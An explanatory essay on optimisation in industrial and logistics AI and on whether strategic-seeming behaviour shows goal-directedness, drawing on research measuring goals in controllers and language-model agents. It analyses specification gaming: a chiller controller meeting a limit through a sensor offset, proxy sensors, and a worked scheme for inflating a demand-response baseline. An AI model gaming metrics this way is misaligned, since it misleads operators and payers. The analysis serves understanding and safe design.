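# Strategic-seeming behaviour in industrial and logistics AI, and whether it shows intent

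## How software optimises plants, warehouses and supply chains

Industrial and logistics AI is software that runs, or helps to run, factories, warehouses and transport networks. It sets reactor temperatures, assigns robots to shelves, and determines how much stock to order and when. Most of it works by optimisation, in which someone chooses a measure, such as energy cost or the number of late orders, and the software searches for the actions that score best on it. Engineers have used optimisation for decades, and the results usually look routine, but some look strategic. For example, the software can build up stock that nobody asked for, avoid interruptions, inflate the baseline against which managers judge it, or undercut a rival in a way that resembles punishment.

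In an invented example, mobile robots in a warehouse carry shelves to workstations, where people pick items for orders. At one station the worker presses the red stop button several times in a week because the robots arrive faster than she can clear them. Over the next fortnight the robots visit her station less often and then stop coming, although the station is open and orders are waiting. Nobody has changed a setting. A supervisor who reads the log might conclude that the robots have learned to avoid the person who switches them off. Whether the software does anything like that, or something else produced the same log, depends on what the software computes and when. A single warehouse may run several different kinds of software at once.

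### The parts of an optimisation problem

An optimiser is software that chooses actions by their expected score on a stated measure, called its objective. GENESIS, a simulator for spreading stock across a network of warehouses, shows why objectives need careful definition. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built it with Mecalux, a supplier of warehouse storage systems and software. In MHL News' *New MIT AI Simulator Optimizes Warehouse Inventory* (2026), Mecalux's chief executive describes the aim as the lowest total network cost together with the highest service level. No program can optimise both without a rule for trading one against the other, since more stock generally improves service but adds cost. One common solution is to keep cost as the objective and make service a constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. For example, the program could minimise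 cost subject to filling 98% of orders on time.

The alternative to a constraint is to put a price on bad service, which allows it when preventing it would cost more. If each late order costs 5 euros in the objective and an extra truck costs 400, the optimiser will leave up to 79 orders late before it hires the truck. This is the right answer to the problem as written, but it may surprise a manager who expected the software to prevent lateness.

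Leaving out a constraint can matter as much as giving one the wrong weight. C.H. Robinson (2026), an American logistics company, promises that its software won't suggest weekly shipments to a car-parts maker that supplies a just-in-time assembly line five days a week. But Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain* describes another of the company's customers that saved more than $1m a year by moving to a weekly schedule. An objective based only on freight cost would probably favour weekly shipments for both firms. The two cases differ only in the requirement that the assembly line never runs out of parts, which someone has to specify in the software.

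The operator, meaning the person or team that runs the site and supervises the software, often wants something that is hard to measure. The software's objective therefore uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. For example, the operator of a cold store wants the food to stay safe, but the software is given the reading from an air sensor near the door. If the software keeps that reading low while the food at the back warms up, it is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose.

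A policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. "Order 200 cartons whenever stock falls to 260" is a policy. A neural network with a million parameters that converts sensor readings into valve positions is also a policy, though nobody can read its rule directly from the parameters.

The planning horizon is how far ahead an optimiser counts the consequences of an action. A factory battery, for example, might be able to charge on cheap electricity at night and discharge the next afternoon, when electricity is expensive. With a one-hour horizon, the optimiser leaves the battery empty because it counts the cost of charging but not the later savings. With the same objective and equipment but a 24-hour horizon, it fills the battery every night.

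### What each kind of system computes

The simplest industrial software follows fixed rules. For example, an interlock closes an inlet valve when a tank is nearly full. The proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard controller in process plants, computes its output from the error between a target and a measurement. It uses three terms: a multiple of the present error, a multiple of the accumulated error, and a multiple of the error's rate of change. An engineer sets the three multipliers, so any cleverness in the controller comes from the engineer and not from learning. The controller also does not plan at run time, because it does not forecast the plant's behaviour or compare alternatives.

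Model predictive control (MPC) does plan at run time. It holds a mathematical model of the plant, and at each step, perhaps once a minute, it uses the model to work out what different sequences of moves would lead to over the next N steps. In a standard version it looks for the sequence that minimises

Σ [ q·(xₖ − x*)² + r·uₖ² ], summed over k = 1 … N,

where xₖ is the predicted state of the plant at step k, x* is the target, uₖ is the control move, and the weights q and r set how much a deviation matters compared with the effort of correcting it. Constraints such as a maximum pressure hold throughout. The controller then carries out the first move only, measures the plant again and solves the whole problem afresh. All this computing has a price. As Nian, Liu and Huang (2020), in *A review On reinforcement learning*, point out, engineers generally keep the horizon short on large systems so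 that the sums finish in time, and the best plan over a short horizon can be a poor one in the long run.

Reinforcement learning moves the work to an earlier stage. A learning program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually adjusts a policy towards the actions that lead to more reward in total. Delayed consequences enter through a value function, which Nian and colleagues write as

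V(x) = r(x) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, u) V(x′).

The value of being in state x is the reward there plus the discounted average value of the states x′ that may follow. The average weights each x′ by its probability P after control action u, and the discount multiplies the result by a factor γ between 0 and 1. This factor determines how far ahead the software effectively plans. With one-minute steps, a reward 100 minutes away keeps about 37% of its value if γ = 0.99, but only about 0.003% if γ = 0.9.

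Once training ends, the usual learned controller only executes its policy, passing sensor readings through a network and outputting an action without making a forecast. The policy may still output actions that cause a loss now and a gain an hour later, because training rewarded that pattern. So behaviour that looks like foresight doesn't establish that the system is looking ahead as it acts. Removing a penalty from an MPC controller's objective can change its next move, whereas removing the same penalty from the reward function of a finished policy has no effect until someone retrains it. The division isn't strict, because engineers can compute an MPC controller's answers in advance and store them, and some learned systems do search ahead with a model while they run.

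Fleet and routing planners assign jobs and routes to vehicles or robots. A typical planner scores every possible pairing of robot and task on factors such as travel time, congestion, battery charge and due time, with lower scores being better, and searches for the set of pairings with the lowest total. It plans at run time and replans whenever orders arrive or an aisle is blocked. Finding the best plan takes too long for a large fleet, so planners use good approximations and may switch between nearly equal plans for trivial reasons. Some of the inputs are estimates that other software updates from past trips. The fleet's behaviour can therefore drift even though nobody changes the planner and the planner itself learns nothing.

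An inventory policy is often just two numbers for each product, the stock level that triggers an order and the amount to order. If a warehouse uses 40 cartons a day and the supplier takes five days, it needs 200 cartons to cover the wait, and a safety stock of 60 raises the trigger to 260. The software that finds these numbers can be far more complex than the resulting rule. GENESIS uses a genetic algorithm, according to MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics (MIT CTL, 2026). Such algorithms simulate many candidate policies, keep the ones that score best, combine and vary them, and repeat. MHL News reports that GENESIS works through thousands of scenarios of demand, transport cost and warehouse capacity, and checks whether moving surplus stock from another site would be cheaper than buying more. This search happens beforehand, in simulation, so if a company adopts the resulting trigger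 levels as fixed rules, its daily ordering involves no planning until somebody runs the search again.

The newest of these systems are language-model agents. They use a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text, to operate tools such as ordering, messaging or scheduling software. NVIDIA's *Multi-Agent Warehouse AI Command Layer Enables Operational Excellence and Supply Chain Intelligence* describes a design in which agents work on top of existing warehouse software. They answer questions in ordinary language, pull evidence from manuals and equipment data, and recommend actions with reasons. C.H. Robinson describes agents that do similar clerical work in ocean freight, though what a company calls an "AI agent" may not use a language model. To price shipments from Shanghai, one agent works out which of the city's two ports the customer means, and another checks terminal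 websites daily for changed fees.

A language-model agent falls partly on each side of the division between planning and executing. It executes a learned policy in the sense that training fixed its parameters months earlier. But it can also write out a plan as it works, and that plan becomes part of the input for its next step. It may also call a routing planner as a tool, so that some of the planning happens in a separate program.

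### Why learned controllers are rare in process plants

Control researchers have studied reinforcement learning extensively, but chemical plants make little use of it. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Imperial College London and Shell, describes reinforcement learning as rarely deployed in real industrial processes and model predictive control (MPC) as the prevailing strategy for complex ones. A bad control action can wreck equipment or cause cascading instability, and plant operators need assurances about stability that are hard to get from a neural network.

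Training is another obstacle. Nian and colleagues note that an agent may need hundreds of thousands of steps to reach even a near-optimal policy, and no plant manager will let a half-trained agent experiment on a live reactor for that long. Training in a simulator avoids the danger, but an accurate simulator is expensive to build and slow to run, and the policy will be only as good as the simulator. An agent trained this way should not outperform an MPC controller that uses the same model and finds the true optimum, so its advantage is speed at run time.

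The remaining option, which Durkin and colleagues prefer, is to learn from the plant's own records. These cover only what past operators and controllers did, so the learning method has to estimate the value of actions that nobody tried. Because it then favours the action with the highest estimate, it tends to select actions whose value it has overestimated. In tests on a simulated polymer reactor, the paper's two baseline methods also left steady offsets from the target. Adding a corrective layer that nudges each proposed action towards a lower learned cost improved the results enough to beat conventional controllers. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to simulation.

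Plants already arrange their controllers in layers. In the traditional arrangement that Nian and colleagues describe, an upper layer called real-time optimisation works out the most profitable steady operating point, and MPC steers the plant towards it. Below that, simple PID loops commonly handle the individual valves. This suggests placing a learned policy near the top, where it sets targets and leaves the moment-to-moment work to controllers whose behaviour engineers understand. Badgwell and Bartusiak, in *A practitioner’s assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, similarly think the technology is unlikely to replace PID or MPC. They see roles for it in tuning those controllers, advising operators during upsets and managing plant-wide disturbances such as the weather. They are judging where the technology fits, not counting installations. If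 they are right, strange behaviour in a plant with a learned component will often have passed through two or three conventional layers before anyone notices it.

### How much companies delegate in late 2026

Warehouses and freight offices have been less cautious, perhaps because their mistakes are less dangerous. The fullest recent figures come from a survey of nearly 2,000 respondents in 21 countries by MIT's Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab and Mecalux. Mecalux sells to the companies the survey describes and develops software with the lab, so it has an interest in the results. According to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational* (2026), agents decide on inventory movements without human approval in 51% of the agentic use cases that companies reported, and on data corrections in 42%. Only 22% of use cases allow an agent to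 make commitments to customers, and 12% allow financial decisions. These are percentages of use cases, so they don't mean that software decides half of all stock movements or that half of all warehouses let it.

The most common form of supervision in the survey is "human-on-the-loop", in which the software acts within set limits while employees watch and can step in. About three in four applications had been at their current stage for less than a year, which leaves little time for odd behaviour to appear or for staff to learn what is normal. Still, Maritime Logistics Professional reports that 57% of organisations expect AI to make or carry out more than a quarter of their day-to-day warehouse decisions on its own by 2028.

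In the MIT and Mecalux survey, 56% of organisations reported agentic AI at large-scale deployment or full integration. But the consultancy Capgemini surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries and found that only 22% had piloted or implemented agents in their supply chains, up from 16% in 2025, according to MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations*. The samples differ, and differing uses of the word "agentic" probably explain some of the gap. MHW Magazine's *Logistics enters new AI era as systems begin acting autonomously* summarises a trend report in which the logistics group DHL uses the word for systems that plan, decide and act towards defined goals with less human intervention. A respondent could reasonably apply that definition to a routing planner with no language model. Of the Capgemini executives, 25% expect fully automated supply chains within three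 to five years, down from 37% a year earlier.

C.H. Robinson makes the boldest claim, that its technology autonomously handles 92% of its fourth-party shipments, which are those for customers who hand over the management of their whole supply chain, including the other carriers and contractors in it. The figure comes from the company's own press release for a product, and it covers one line of business rather than all of the roughly 37 million shipments that Computer Weekly says the company manages each year. The Computer Weekly article also quotes a Gartner analyst who places AI at the "peak of inflated expectations". Still, the claim covers a wide range of work, from creating the order and choosing the carrier and route to handling exceptions and paying the carrier. Payment is a kind of decision that most companies in the MIT and Mecalux survey still leave to people.

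## What makes behaviour goal-directed

People who work with such software often explain its behaviour by what it is trying to do, saying for example that a controller wants to save energy or that the robots are avoiding a station. This can be just a figure of speech, but it can also be the best available way to predict what the software will do next. Behaviour is goal-directed if an observer can predict it well by assuming that the system pursues a particular outcome, and if the behaviour changes when the route to that outcome changes.

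### Goals as a way to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. He called this the intentional stance. The alternatives are to predict the system's behaviour from its physics or from its design.

The rule "heat when the room is below 19 degrees" predicts everything a thermostat does, and adding that the thermostat wants a warm room does not improve the prediction. Someone could also predict an MPC controller's moves from its design, by solving its optimisation problem separately, but it is much easier to assume that the controller will keep the plant near the target with as little effort as its limits allow. This assumption still works after an operator changes the target or tightens a pressure limit. It is also close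 to literally true, because engineers wrote that objective into the program.

A frozen learned policy, one that no longer changes after training, has no readable rule, so assuming it pursues its training reward may be the only practical way to predict what it will do. But this can fail in conditions unlike those of training. An online essay, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the problem with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up each position in a huge table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The program that searches still plays perfectly, while the one with the table loses to almost anybody. A frozen policy is more flexible than a table, but it has the same weakness.

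The essay also warns that talk of goals may reflect the observer's ignorance. People once explained wind and rain by the wishes of gods, and stopped when they had better models. Similarly, if an engineer found that the fleet planner's travel-time estimate for one station had doubled, "the robots are avoiding her" would no longer help predict where the robots went.

A language-model agent usually has a goal written in its instructions, which predicts much of what it does. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through small grid mazes towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and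 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from texts about games. If so, an operator needs to know more than the instructions to predict what such an agent will do.

Agents can also follow their instructions less closely over a long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving agents a goal and then exposing them to competing objectives. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, but every model tested drifted to some degree.

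### Whether the system would adapt

If predicting a system's behaviour from a goal were enough to make it goal-directed, a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe would qualify, because it behaves as if it aimed to stop the flow. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) excludes the rock with a causal definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

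The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that is an agent will switch to choosing left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed mostly on the right but the ice got so bad that the mouse usually slid the wrong way. A mouse that always chose right would do equally well at the start, but it would not count as an agent under the paper's definition because it would not adapt to either change.

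The method can also separate ends from means. If the experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, changes in the ice no longer affect the mouse's choice, so its position was only a means. But the result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the model leaves out the true goal, the method will label the variables that lead directly to it as goals instead. An operator who modelled orders and stock levels but left out late deliveries could conclude that holding stock is one of the software's goals.

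Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The finished policy generally isn't, because it stays the same when its actions begin to have different effects. An operator who changes those effects on site and sees no response has therefore learned little about why training produced the behaviour.

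A model predictive controller adapts if someone updates its model of the plant. An operator can tell a language-model agent in one sentence that a supplier now needs nine days to deliver instead of five, and the agent may start ordering earlier without retraining.

Periodic retraining makes the boundary harder to draw. Kenton and colleagues discuss recommendation software designed to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it has no incentive to change people's opinions. But if engineers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, and therefore the policy. The whole system may then still influence people in a goal-directed way. By the same reasoning, a controller that a company retrains every month on its plant records may ignore a change for weeks and then adapt to it.

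### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's criterion into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They compare two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that it acts at random, and the other that it favours actions which raise a utility U, a score for the suspected goal. For a single decision among n options,

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing uniformly among the n actions available. The goal is represented by a utility function U, and the predicted probability of action a in state s, p(a | s), is proportional to exp(β · E[U | a, s]), where β sets how strongly the prediction depends on expected utility. MEG is the average of ln p(a | s) − ln(1/n) over the actions the system takes, using the value of β that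 makes this average largest.

Here s is what the system observes, a is the action it takes, E[U | a, s] is the expected utility of that action, and the average is over the system's actual behaviour. The number β sets how strongly the imagined optimiser favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always picking the best action. Because β is chosen to fit the behaviour best, a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. "Maximum entropy" means that, of all the policies that reach a given average utility, the formula uses the most random one, because it assumes the least.

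In their example, a mouse sees cheese on one side and moves towards it 80% of the time. Utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative.

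Policies score lower on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) when their goal is easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG for optimal policies in a small simulated world with a cliff. The score was 37.8 with one goal square but 18.9 with four, because more policies would do well by accident. Similarly, a warehouse program that never runs out of a product is weak evidence of goal-directedness if nobody buys that product.

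One of their theorems matters for software that seems to hoard. If a decision affects an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome, provided the observer considers every possible utility over each. For example, if ordering affects late deliveries only through the stock level, a program that orders to prevent lateness will look at least as goal-directed towards stock as towards punctuality. An observer therefore can't tell from a high score for stock whether the stock is an end or a means.

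An operator cannot compute MEG from logs alone, because it requires running other policies in the same environment, which in a plant would require a good simulator. MEG also describes behaviour only under the conditions in which it is measured. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones that happen to predict behaviour well in those conditions.

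### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A capable agent may succeed with little effort, and a weak one may fail while doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

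In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that it could repeat as often as it liked. To estimate what full use of its capabilities would achieve, the researchers first tested how accurately the model could judge the height of one block when that was the whole task. They then simulated the towers that an agent with those errors would choose. In an invented example, random towers average 15 cm, full use of capabilities would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. The model therefore achieves 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random choice, which gives a goal-directedness (GD) score of 0.75.

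Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness even on tasks with five or fewer blocks, often because they took too few measurements when judging block heights was only part of a larger task. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests the measure captures something general about a model. But these models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those often made up the environment's replies. The method also works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts, which many supply-chain jobs don't.

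### The dispute over objectivity

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A measurement must start either from a system's behaviour or from its internal states.
2. Measuring from behaviour requires a formal model that specifies the possible goals, and behaviour alone doesn't settle which to include. A mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger.
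3. The formal models that are simple enough to compute leave out the influence of other agents. With two mice, each choice may depend on what the other mouse will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.
4. Measuring from internal states requires goals to leave recognisable traces. But different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, and a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse can learn to find cheese while tracking only something yellow.
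5. On Dennett's view, several accounts of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

They conclude that a score describes how well the observer's formal model fits the system, not an underlying property of the system.

Some of their examples are weaker than their argument. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, and another that falls into a black hole whichever way it moves. In both cases random behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour, so they worry that a measure will count the mouse as goal-directed. But if every action has the same expected utility, the MEG formula predicts random choice for any value of β and gives a score of 0, which seems right.

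Specifying the goal is a more serious problem, and the measures don't remove it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends heavily on the choice of variables. In their cliff experiment, the optimal policy for the wide goal region always headed for the nearest squares, so it looked more goal-directed towards those squares than towards the whole region that the reward covered. Still, once an observer has fixed the variables and the conditions, anyone who repeats the calculation should get the same score. The score depends on those choices without being subjective, just as speed depends on a frame of reference. Experiments can narrow the choice of goals further, for example by replacing the cheese with another food.

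The difficulty with two mice is computational. It may make goal-directedness impossible to measure in a warehouse full of interacting optimisers, but those optimisers could still be goal-directed.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. These programs did no better than chance. The result counts against one way of reading goals from weights, though not against every way of looking inside a system. Arghal and colleagues examined activations, the temporary values inside a model while it runs. They trained a decoder to reconstruct from these the maze an agent was navigating, and on average it placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Of the agent's moves that were wrong in the real maze, about 58% would have been right in the decoded one. Many of its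 errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

However, a decoder can find information that the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once. They call the causal link between the decoded information and the agent's choices an open challenge.

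*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) treats this kind of evidence as central and calls for intervention-based tests to distinguish the appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. Such tests could classify some systems differently from the causal definition. Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat as an agent, but it does store a target, which anyone can change by turning the dial. A frozen policy may pursue its target more skilfully without having any comparable setting to change. Finding a stored goal would also only partly answer Rajcic and Søgaard, since an engineer would still have to work out what the stored information refers to.

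Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend observing systems in realistic simulations. The disagreement may therefore matter less to an operator than it first appears.

### What a finding of goal-directedness allows

Knowing that a system is goal-directed mainly helps to predict its behaviour. If tests show that a warehouse fleet is goal-directed towards short trips, the supervisor can expect the robots to neglect any station that becomes slow to serve and to return when it speeds up. She still doesn't know whether they acted partly to avoid the worker with the stop button, which is what a claim of intent would require. An outcome can have a high MEG score whether it is an end, a means or a by-product that always accompanies them. The causal test comes closer to showing intent, because it identifies which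 outcomes the choice of action responds to. But if the fleet ran on a frozen policy, the result would mostly describe the training process, which ended before the worker pressed the button.

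## How a single optimiser comes to look strategic

A single optimiser with an ordinary objective can seem to prepare for events, bend rules or protect itself. An engineer who knows its objective, planning horizon and learning method can often trace step by step how such behaviour arises. A controller for large cooling plants is one system that its builders described in enough detail to make this possible. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested it with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-management systems.

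### DeepMind's chiller controller

A chiller plant makes cold water for air conditioning. The chillers work like large refrigerators, moving heat from the building's water into a second loop called the condenser water, and cooling towers outside get rid of that heat by evaporation. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the controller ran two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Its objective was to use as little energy as possible. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

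1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on.
2. It generated about 100,000 possible actions. Each action had 12 dimensions, such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers, and each obeyed a set of fixed limits.
3. Ten neural networks predicted, for every action, the average power use over the next 15 minutes and the extreme values of 24 measurements that had to stay within bounds.
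4. It discarded the actions that it predicted would break any of those 24 constraints.
5. It usually carried out the remaining action with the best energy score.

Unlike most learned controllers, this one compared the predicted results of different actions while it ran, so changing a limit changed its next action. A change in the plant, such as cleaning a heat exchanger, affected its choices more slowly because the engineers retrained the networks on the latest data only once a day.

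The ten networks often disagreed, and the controller used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Its energy score was μ + σ, where μ is the average predicted power use and σ is the standard deviation of the ten predictions, and lower was better. In an invented example, action A has a predicted use of 500 kW with σ = 10, and action B has 490 kW with σ = 30. The controller chooses A, because 510 is less than 520, and so appears cautious. But in 5% of steps it tried actions to gather data, and the score became μ − σ, which favours B, at 460 against 490. An operator would therefore see a cautious controller try something odd about once every 100 minutes, as if it were probing the plant, although the engineers had programmed both behaviours.

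Luo and colleagues tested the controller for three months at each site, alternating daily with Trane's existing rule-based controller. They compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the first two hours after each handover. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather, when the machines ran close to full capacity and the controller had less to optimise.

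### What the engineers found when they looked closer

The controller often made the condenser water colder than the old rules did. This meant running the cooling towers harder, but it made the chillers' work easier, and the plant as a whole used less power. This is instrumental optimisation, which means bringing about an intermediate outcome only because it improves the score on the objective. Cold condenser water had no value in the objective, and the controller would have stopped producing it if the chillers had stopped benefiting.

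A second discovery looked more like rule-breaking. The water supplied to the building could be no warmer than 45°F (about 7°C), yet the controller told a chiller to produce water at 47°F. The limit applied to the main supply sensor, and the sensor inside the chiller read 2°F higher, so a chiller set to 47°F produced a reading of exactly 45°F on the main sensor. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, and it did save energy. However, the controller had only learned how a setting affects a reading. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have supplied water that was too warm while every record showed compliance.

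At other times the constraints contradicted each other, so step 4 discarded every candidate. The controller then produced no action and the plant went back to the old rules, which an operator might have mistaken for a refusal to work. The engineers had drawn up the list of constraints with Trane and the building managers, who had never had to write down everything they would object to. Luo and colleagues admit that the resulting behaviour "didn't match our expectations". They also found that the constraints barred the controller from some actions the plant had been taking under the old rules.

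In early versions, the networks' predictions often did not depend on the actions. The old controller had nearly always chosen the same settings, so the networks could predict energy use well from the weather and demand alone. A controller that relies on such predictions has little basis for preferring one action to another, and anyone who looked for a purpose behind its choices would have been misled. The engineers caught the fault with tests based on their knowledge of the plant. For example, they changed the number of running chillers in the input from two to one and checked whether the predicted energy use moved in the right direction.

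### Newer deployments

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that controls a server room's air-cooling units, which blow air over pipes of cold water. The system was trained on a commercial data centre's own records. In 2,000 hours of experiments there, it saved 14–21% of the cooling system's energy without breaking a safety limit.

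Teamwork could emerge from the reward function without anyone asking for it. The function subtracts the cube of each fan's speed, because a fan's power use grows with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed therefore incur 2 × (½)³ = ¼ of the penalty for one fan at full speed, while moving roughly the same amount of air. With this reward, a controller will tend to spread the work over many units, and idle units may seem to help a busy one.

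The reward also subtracts a heat penalty, ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)), for each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers. T is the sensor's reading and ρ is the safety threshold. The penalty is about 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 at three degrees above it. Because the penalty starts to rise before the threshold, the reward favours keeping a safety margin, whose width depends on the weights the engineers chose. The clean safety record also depends on those weights, because the formula penalises overheating without forbidding it.

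Meta reported in 2024 that a learned policy had been setting the airflow in one of its data-centre regions since 2021. According to Meta, the policy cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and the company had begun extending it to other existing data centres. Meta trained the policy in a simulator that included conditions missing from the historical records. Such a policy might respond well to a heatwave unlike any its site had experienced, and staff could mistake this for foresight on the day.

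### How a longer horizon looks like preparation

Optimising over a longer period can make a system appear to prepare for events. In an invented example, a cold store's electricity price peaks for three hours every afternoon. Holding the store's temperature through the peak takes 300 kWh, which costs €120 at €0.40 per kWh. The controller could instead cool the store further beforehand and leave the compressors off during the peak. This takes 360 kWh rather than 300, because a colder store lets in more heat, but it costs only €36 at the earlier price of €0.10 per kWh.

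A controller with a one-hour planning horizon never does this, for the same reason that the one-hour optimiser described earlier left the factory battery empty. Three hours before the peak, a controller with a six-hour horizon can compare the whole €36 with the whole €120, so it starts cooling. The staff see the compressors run hard while the store is already cold, then stop just as the price jumps.

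A controller with an intermediate horizon gets only part of the saving. Suppose the compressors can use at most 120 kWh an hour for extra cooling. With a two-hour horizon, the controller's forecast includes the peak only one hour before it starts. The controller then spends €12 on extra cooling, which covers the first hour of the peak. The other two hours cost €80. The total is €92, which is less than €120 but much more than €36. A manager might call this controller less prudent than the six-hour one, although the two differ only in the length of their horizons.

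Cooling in advance also depends on the prices. It takes 20% more energy, so it saves money only if the peak price is more than 1.2 times the earlier price. Under a flat tariff, even a controller with a perfect forecast and a six-hour horizon would run the compressors through the afternoon as usual. Similarly, a stock-ordering program that buys before a supplier raises its prices seems to hoard, but it does so only while the expected price rise exceeds the cost of storage.

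An optimiser's planning horizon can also rule out an explanation for its behaviour. DeepMind's chiller controller counted energy use over the next 15 minutes and ignored prices. If it had cooled a building hours before a price peak, it could not have been planning for the peak. Some newer designs look further ahead. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, proposes a chiller scheduler that combines a learned policy with a forecast of cooling demand.

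### Scoring well while defeating the purpose

*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated cooling plant in which a program chooses how many chillers to run to save energy. The simplest task has no temperature limit, so the best policy is to run none. If the rules require one or two chillers, the best policy is to run one. The designers chose these tasks because the answers are obvious, but the tasks also show that an energy objective without a temperature limit rewards running as few chillers as the rules allow.

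Specification gaming becomes harder to spot when the flaw lies in a payment rule. Many electricity grid operators pay large customers to use less power when supplies are short. The operator measures a customer's savings against a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would otherwise have used. In a hypothetical scheme, the baseline for three afternoon hours is the customer's average use in those hours over five ordinary days. On days when the operator asks for cuts, the customer receives €0.50 for every kWh below the baseline.

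Suppose a factory uses an extra 100 kWh in each of the three hours on all five baseline days. The extra 1,500 kWh costs €300 at €0.20 per kWh. The baseline then rises by 100 kWh an hour, so on each event day the factory earns an extra €150 for using what it would have used anyway. It has lost €150 after one event day, breaks even after two, and makes a profit from the third on.

In general, the trick pays if

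n × s > 5 × p,

where n is the number of event days, s is the payment per kWh and p is the price of electricity. The amount of extra use cancels out. If inflating the baseline pays at all, it pays to inflate it as far as the equipment allows, so an optimiser that finds the trick will probably take it to the limit. But if the scheme required a new baseline after every two event days, the trick would never make a profit.

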